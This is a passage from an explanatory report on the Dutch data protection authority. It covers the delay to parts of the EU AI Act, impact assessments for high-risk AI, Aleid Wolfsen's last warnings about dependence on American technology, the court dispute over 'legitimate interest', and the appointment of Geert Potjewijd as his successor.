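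The missing standards are also the best argument for the Omnibus. Without standards, companies would have had to guess from August 2026 what the requirements meant in practice and risk a fine if they guessed wrong. In October 2024 the AP was already worried that three years might be too short to write product standards for AI.

Supporters of the Omnibus also had economic reasons. The Europese Commissie's *Voorstel voor een Verordening van het Europees Parlement en de Raad* (2025) aimed to simplify how the act is carried out, and the Dutch cabinet described its main purpose as reducing the burden on companies without weakening the law's goals. The VVD, which regards AI as an important source of productivity growth, warned that Europe was already far behind the United States and China.

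The AP's own evidence therefore supports delaying only the requirements that depend on technical standards. The Netherlands could have named and funded its supervisors without such standards, and organisations can identify the AI systems they use without them.

On 6 March 2026, the Dutch government told parliament in *Naderend Raadscompromis Omnibus AI* (2026) that the member states would probably reach a compromise on the AI omnibus on 13 March, earlier than expected. The Tijdelijke commissie Grondrechten en Constitutionele toetsing (2026), parliament's temporary committee on fundamental rights, had decided the day before to start examining the proposal. The Staten-Generaal (2026) recorded that parliament's rapporteurs discussed the AP's role and capacity with regulators on 29 April.

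The AP correctly predicted that the proposal would prolong the uncertainty. The amendment took effect only six days before the rules for recruitment systems were originally due to apply, so companies that had prepared on time had spent eight months not knowing whether they needed to. The uncertainty about the dates, at least, has now ended.

Job applicants must wait 16 months longer for the safeguards on recruitment systems, which weakens their legal protection. The practical loss is smaller than the delay suggests, because no Dutch regulator could have enforced those safeguards in August 2026. It is still unknown whether companies are now doing less to control their systems, since the AP published no measurement from before the delay to compare with and the requirements do not start for another year.

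### Preparing organisations for the rules

The AP could explain the rules without the implementing act. In autumn 2024 it gave priority to the rules that would apply first, those on AI literacy and prohibited practices. It asked companies, citizens and public bodies for input on the bans on AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities. In its position paper on literacy, the AP argued that everyone in the country needs basic knowledge of how AI works and where it falls short. It also pointed out that organisations often adopt AI to save money, but first have to spend a good deal on trained staff and controls.

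An organisation also has to recognise that it has an AI system. The AP says a system can qualify even if it stopped learning after it was built, while software that only follows rules written by people does not. Organisations often label AI systems as ordinary algorithms, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026), and may then miss their duties under the act altogether.

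In August 2026, shortly after Wolfsen had left, the AP urged organisations to start practising the fundamental rights impact assessment. From December 2027, government bodies and companies that provide public services, such as transport or healthcare, must complete one before they use most high-risk systems. So must organisations that use AI to assess people's financial risks, as Monterie (2026), in *AP waarschuwt*, explained. A municipality that wants to use a recruitment system would have to:

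1. describe the process in which it will use the system, such as the first selection of applicants;
2. state for how long and how often it will use it;
3. identify the groups of people whom the system may affect;
4. work out what harm it could do to them, using the information the maker supplies;
5. explain how staff will oversee the system;
6. decide what to do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

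The organisation must then report the results of the assessment to the AP. A private shop that uses the same system to hire staff does not have to do the assessment. The assessment covers how one organisation will use the system, while the maker's checks cover the product in general. Much of the work overlaps with the privacy assessment under the GDPR, and the AP advises that organisations can do both at once.

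The AP started a pilot in which participants test the European reporting form and get feedback on their approach. They could sign up until 21 September 2026. The AP may learn more from the assessment than from the GDPR's little-used duty to consult it in advance. Organisations must report even when they see no serious problem, so the AP should hear about many more systems and will need staff to read the reports.

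## Wolfsen's last warnings, the criticism of his record and his successor, 2025 to 2026

Wolfsen left the AP on 31 July 2026, before it received any powers under the AI Act. In his last year and a half as chair, he spoke about AI in several interviews, and some of his warnings concerned matters well outside the AP's field.

When the AP published its tests of companion chatbots in February 2025, Wolfsen said that the makers had to tell users they were not talking to a real person, according to DutchNews.nl (2025). The AI Act's rules on this disclosure took effect two days after his term ended.

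He wanted the government to be just as open. During the Week van de Rechtsstaat, a week of events about the rule of law, he said public bodies should always state when they had used an algorithm in reaching a decision and explain its part, for example in the decision letter. Judges and objections committees should then examine what the algorithm had done, even if neither the citizen nor the lawyer had raised it. According to an undated Computable report, which must be from 2023 or later, his reason was that discrimination in the run-up to a decision almost always affects whether the decision is lawful.

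This proposal works only if public bodies disclose that a model selected a file and judges examine how it was used. Wolfsen had told the parliamentary inquiry in 2023 that judges cannot examine a model's role if they do not know about it. Even if both do this, courts would see only some of the harm, because people who are selected for a check and found to have done nothing wrong usually receive no decision they could appeal.

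### Dependence on American companies

On 19 June 2026, Wolfsen warned on the radio programme *Sven op 1* that half the Dutch government would come to a halt the next day if the American president wanted it. President Trump had asked the American company Anthropic to block foreign access to two advanced AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of national security concerns. The block applied to allies too. According to NPO Radio 1's *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*, Wolfsen found it striking that the company had obeyed even though Trump had not used any legal power. It is unclear what happened to the block afterwards.

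"Half the government" was a figure of speech, and Wolfsen gave no count of the systems at risk. The Anthropic case is weak evidence for his claim, because the models were new and few government offices can have depended on them. His other example was more relevant, because it involved services that people relied on every day. He said that judges at the International Criminal Court in The Hague, whose rulings had displeased Trump, could no longer use Gmail or make payments after the president had asked technology companies to shut them out.

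He wanted health data, contacts with the government, other sensitive data and banking systems out of American hands, but thought the rest could stay. The AP often told large public bodies to make exit plans so that they could quickly move their data or switch to an alternative, but he said such plans were often missing. He also called on European governments to develop their own AI systems and storage, presumably because an exit plan is of little use without another system to move to.

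Wolfsen praised Amsterdam, Copenhagen and a German state for making themselves less dependent. He also welcomed a decision by Willemijn Aerdts, the state secretary for the digital economy, to stop the American firm Kyndryl from buying Solvinity. Solvinity runs the infrastructure behind DigiD, the login for Dutch government services.

The *Reformatorisch Dagblad* published an interview with him on 6 July 2026. Its headline, as given in Drimble's *Vertrekkend AP-baas Aleid Wolfsen* (2026), quotes him as saying that people throw their whole lives into chatbots and never get them back. He also called Europe's protection of fundamental rights the best in the world. None of these reports mentions him speaking about loss of control over AI or human extinction.

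Europeans have a right to make companies erase their data, but it helps little once a company has trained a model on their conversations. Whether a company may train on conversations without consent often depends on a legal ground in the GDPR that the AP, under Wolfsen, interpreted more narrowly than the EU's highest court later did.

### The dispute over "legitimate interest"

The GDPR lists six grounds on which an organisation may use personal data. One is consent. Another is "legitimate interest", on which companies often rely when they have not asked for consent. As the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2024) explains, an organisation has to meet three conditions to use it:

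1. The organisation, or someone else, has a legitimate interest.
2. It needs the data to serve that interest.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

In guidance from November 2019, the AP interpreted the first condition narrowly. An interest counted only if the law recognised it as worth protecting, and a purely commercial interest did not count. A company that only wanted to make money therefore failed at the first condition, no matter how little data it used or how little people minded.

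The AP applied this reading to the Dutch tennis association, the KNLTB, which had sold its members' details to two sponsors in June 2018. One, a sports shop, received names and addresses to post a leaflet. The other, a gambling company, also received dates of birth, telephone numbers and email addresses for a telephone campaign, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond v Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2024). Some members complained, and on 20 December 2019 the AP fined the association €525,000. The association went to court and argued that any interest is legitimate unless it is against the law.

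In 2020 the AP also fined VoetbalTV, a platform that filmed amateur football matches, €575,000. A district court annulled this fine in November 2020 because the AP had misread the law. On appeal, the Council of State found in 2022 that the AP had overlooked VoetbalTV's non-commercial interests, and left open the question about commercial ones. VoetbalTV had already gone bankrupt during the dispute, as lawyers at DLA Piper noted.

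The EU court ruled on 4 October 2024 that a legitimate interest does not have to be laid down in law and can be commercial, as long as it is lawful. The other two conditions are still demanding. According to the ruling in *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond tegen Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2025), the association could pass on the data only if this was strictly necessary and the members' rights did not outweigh its interest.

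The EU court did not approve the sale itself, but left the judges in Amsterdam to apply these conditions. The AP was wrong about the principle but may still have been right about the tennis association, because the judges have to consider what members could reasonably expect, and few people who join a tennis club expect a gambling company to call them.

The AP promised to change its guidance because the "legal reality" had changed. According to Computable, it added that the ruling did not mean companies could do as they liked. In its annual report for 2024, the AP cited the case as an example of a court correcting the regulator.

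Lawyers who advise companies were less forgiving. *New chair of the Netherlands' DPA*, by Meijer and Brand, looked back on major controversies over Wolfsen's "ultra-strict interpretation", and Hogan Lovells' *CJEU clears the air* called the AP's reading "business hampering". The harshest critics were Zwenne and Tempelman (2025), who argued in *AP moet haar uitleg van begrippen en regels uit de AVG consulteren* that organisations had to reckon with an untenable reading for about five years. They wrote that the AP should have known better, because earlier EU rulings and a 2014 opinion by Europe's privacy regulators, including the AP's predecessor, already suggested a different reading. A European Commission official had also written to Wolfsen in March 2020, and the newspaper NRC later reported that Brussels found the Dutch regulator too strict.

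Neither of them is neutral, since Zwenne represents clients in cases against the AP and Tempelman works for the employers' organisation VNO-NCW. The EU court nevertheless agreed with them on the main point. The answer was probably less obvious than they suggest. In August 2023 the court asked the Amsterdam judges whether they still needed a ruling after a related judgment on Meta, and the judges said they did.

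Zwenne and Tempelman wanted the AP to consult the public before it adopts such readings. At a parliamentary round table on 4 December 2024, Wolfsen objected that consultation would take a lot of time, which the AP did not have. They replied that years of litigation had taken more time. On 20 May 2025 the lower house adopted an amendment to a data protection bill that requires the AP to consult interested parties, where appropriate, before it lays down how it interprets or enforces the GDPR.

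The ruling also affects AI, as Gauci (2024) pointed out within four weeks in *The KNLTB Case*. Developers train models on text and images from huge numbers of people and cannot ask each of them for consent. Under the AP's old reading, a developer with only commercial aims would have failed the first condition. Now it can meet that condition, but it must still show that it needs the personal data and that people's rights do not outweigh its interest. In May 2024 the AP had stated that scraping, the automated copying of data from websites, was almost always illegal. Zwenne and Tempelman consider this another of the AP's poorly argued positions.

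### Too strict or too lenient?

Amnesty International and the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom had nearly the opposite complaint. On Wolfsen's last day, they asked his successor for more enforcement in *Welkomstbrief aan de nieuwe voorzitter van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2026). They argued that the time for raising awareness is over because organisations know their duties and refuse to change. Their examples come from the government. They wrote that the police use facial recognition without following privacy rules, and have admitted in several proceedings to holding data unlawfully but have not deleted it. They also wrote that public bodies continue to profile people in policing, welfare and migration, although this discriminates. They want the government to stop using algorithms for this profiling.

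The AP's fines are a partial answer to the letter. In 2024 it fined Uber €290 million, its highest ever, for unlawfully sending drivers' data to the United States. It also fined the company behind the taxi app Yango €100 million for storing data on Russian servers, according to DutchNews.nl's *Big tech lawyer to chair Dutch privacy watchdog AP*. But the letter is about the state, not companies, and the AP has done less there, though in February 2026 it fined ten municipalities for unlawfully processing information about Muslims.

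In March 2025 the AP had sent parliament an evaluation of its work from 2018 to 2023, by Tilburg University and the consultancy Berenschot. The researchers could not establish whether the AP was effective. It counted the complaints it handled, the fines it imposed and the investigations it finished, but it did not measure whether people's data were any safer as a result. The main findings appear in the government's response, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025):

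- The AP had widened its mission from protecting personal data to protecting citizens in the digital world. The researchers called this a "great promise" that it did not yet have the capacity to keep.
- It had put more emphasis on legal enforcement and relatively less on explaining what the GDPR means in practice.
- The people they interviewed understood the need for deterrence but wanted clearer answers about what is allowed. Several would have preferred the AP to keep to its core GDPR tasks and do them very well.

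The committee that supervised the evaluation added that not everyone saw why the AP should deal with AI that uses no personal data.

The state secretary for justice, Struycken, replied on 14 July 2025 that the evaluation did not give the insight into efficiency and effectiveness that the law requires. He attributed this mainly to the missing measurements, not to the researchers. The AP agreed to develop indicators with the ministry. Struycken also asked it to separate the work it cannot refuse, such as complaints and reports of data leaks, from the work it starts itself, and to calculate what its main products cost. The AP promised to explain more clearly what is and is not allowed.

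Separating the two kinds of work would show how much room the AP has for inspecting algorithms on its own initiative. That room is probably shrinking. Complaints and tips about possible privacy violations rose by 75% in 2025 to more than 13,500, as Monterie (2026), in *Klachtenregen bij Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*, reported. (This is apparently a narrower count than the one Wolfsen gave the inquiry.)

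The lawyers' and the civil rights groups' criticisms are largely compatible, because the AP could be too strict with companies about one vague rule and too lenient with the government about clear ones. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interest for their official tasks, so the AP's strict reading of that ground did not affect how the police or the tax authority carry out those tasks. The EU court's ruling supports the charge that the AP was too strict with companies. Wolfsen himself supported the charge that it was too lenient with the government in 2023, when he told the inquiry that the AP had started far too few investigations on its own initiative.

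They do disagree about what the AP should do next. Many of the people interviewed for the evaluation wanted the AP to explain more, while Amnesty and Bits of Freedom think explaining no longer helps. Both may be right, but about different organisations. A small company may not know whether it can rely on legitimate interest, but a tax authority that has already been fined twice knows it needs a legal ground for its lists. The AP would still have to divide the same staff between both kinds of organisation.

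The views on AI can't be reconciled in the same way, because those who want the AP to limit itself to the GDPR are asking it to do less about algorithms that use no personal data, while the cabinet's draft law would have it do much more.

### Geert Potjewijd

Wolfsen's successor, Geert Potjewijd, took office on 1 August 2026 for a five-year term, with the possibility of a second. He had spent 27 years at the law firm De Brauw Blackstone Westbroek, where he chaired the board and later co-led the data protection practice. He defended TikTok and its Chinese parent company against a claim on behalf of four million Dutch users, who received no payout. He also acted for Uber, which later received the AP's highest fine, and for the software firms Oracle and Salesforce in a class action over tracking cookies. The Dutch Supreme Court still has to decide whether the class action can go ahead.

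Monterie reported that Bits of Freedom and other privacy groups think this work damages the credibility an AP chair needs. Others think it makes him an expert. Wolfsen, by contrast, came to the job from politics and knew little about privacy law.

Until May 2027, Potjewijd may not take part in discussions about several large technology companies that he or his firm represented, according to Drimble's *Voorzitter Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens moet afzijdig blijven over ex-klanten* (2026). The other two members of the AP's board can deal with those companies. But the restriction lasts only about nine months of his five-year term. It is also harder to apply to general positions, such as new guidance on legitimate interest, which would affect most of his former clients.

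Potjewijd has said little about AI so far. When the cabinet appointed him, he said that digitalisation and AI affect everyone and that the AP's supervision therefore matters, according to DutchNews.nl.

He will have less money than Wolfsen had in his last year. The budget will fall to €56.8 million in 2027, a smaller cut than the government had announced a year earlier, but larger cuts follow from 2028. By 2030 the budget will be €49.4 million, about 18% below the 2026 level before inflation. Sandra Molenaar, director of the consumer association Consumentenbond, called the cuts incomprehensible at a time of growing data leaks and the rise of AI.

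The AP still says it needs €100 million. Nobody had measured what the AP achieves with its money, so the evaluation could not show whether it needs that much, and it gives the government no evidence that the AP can manage with less.
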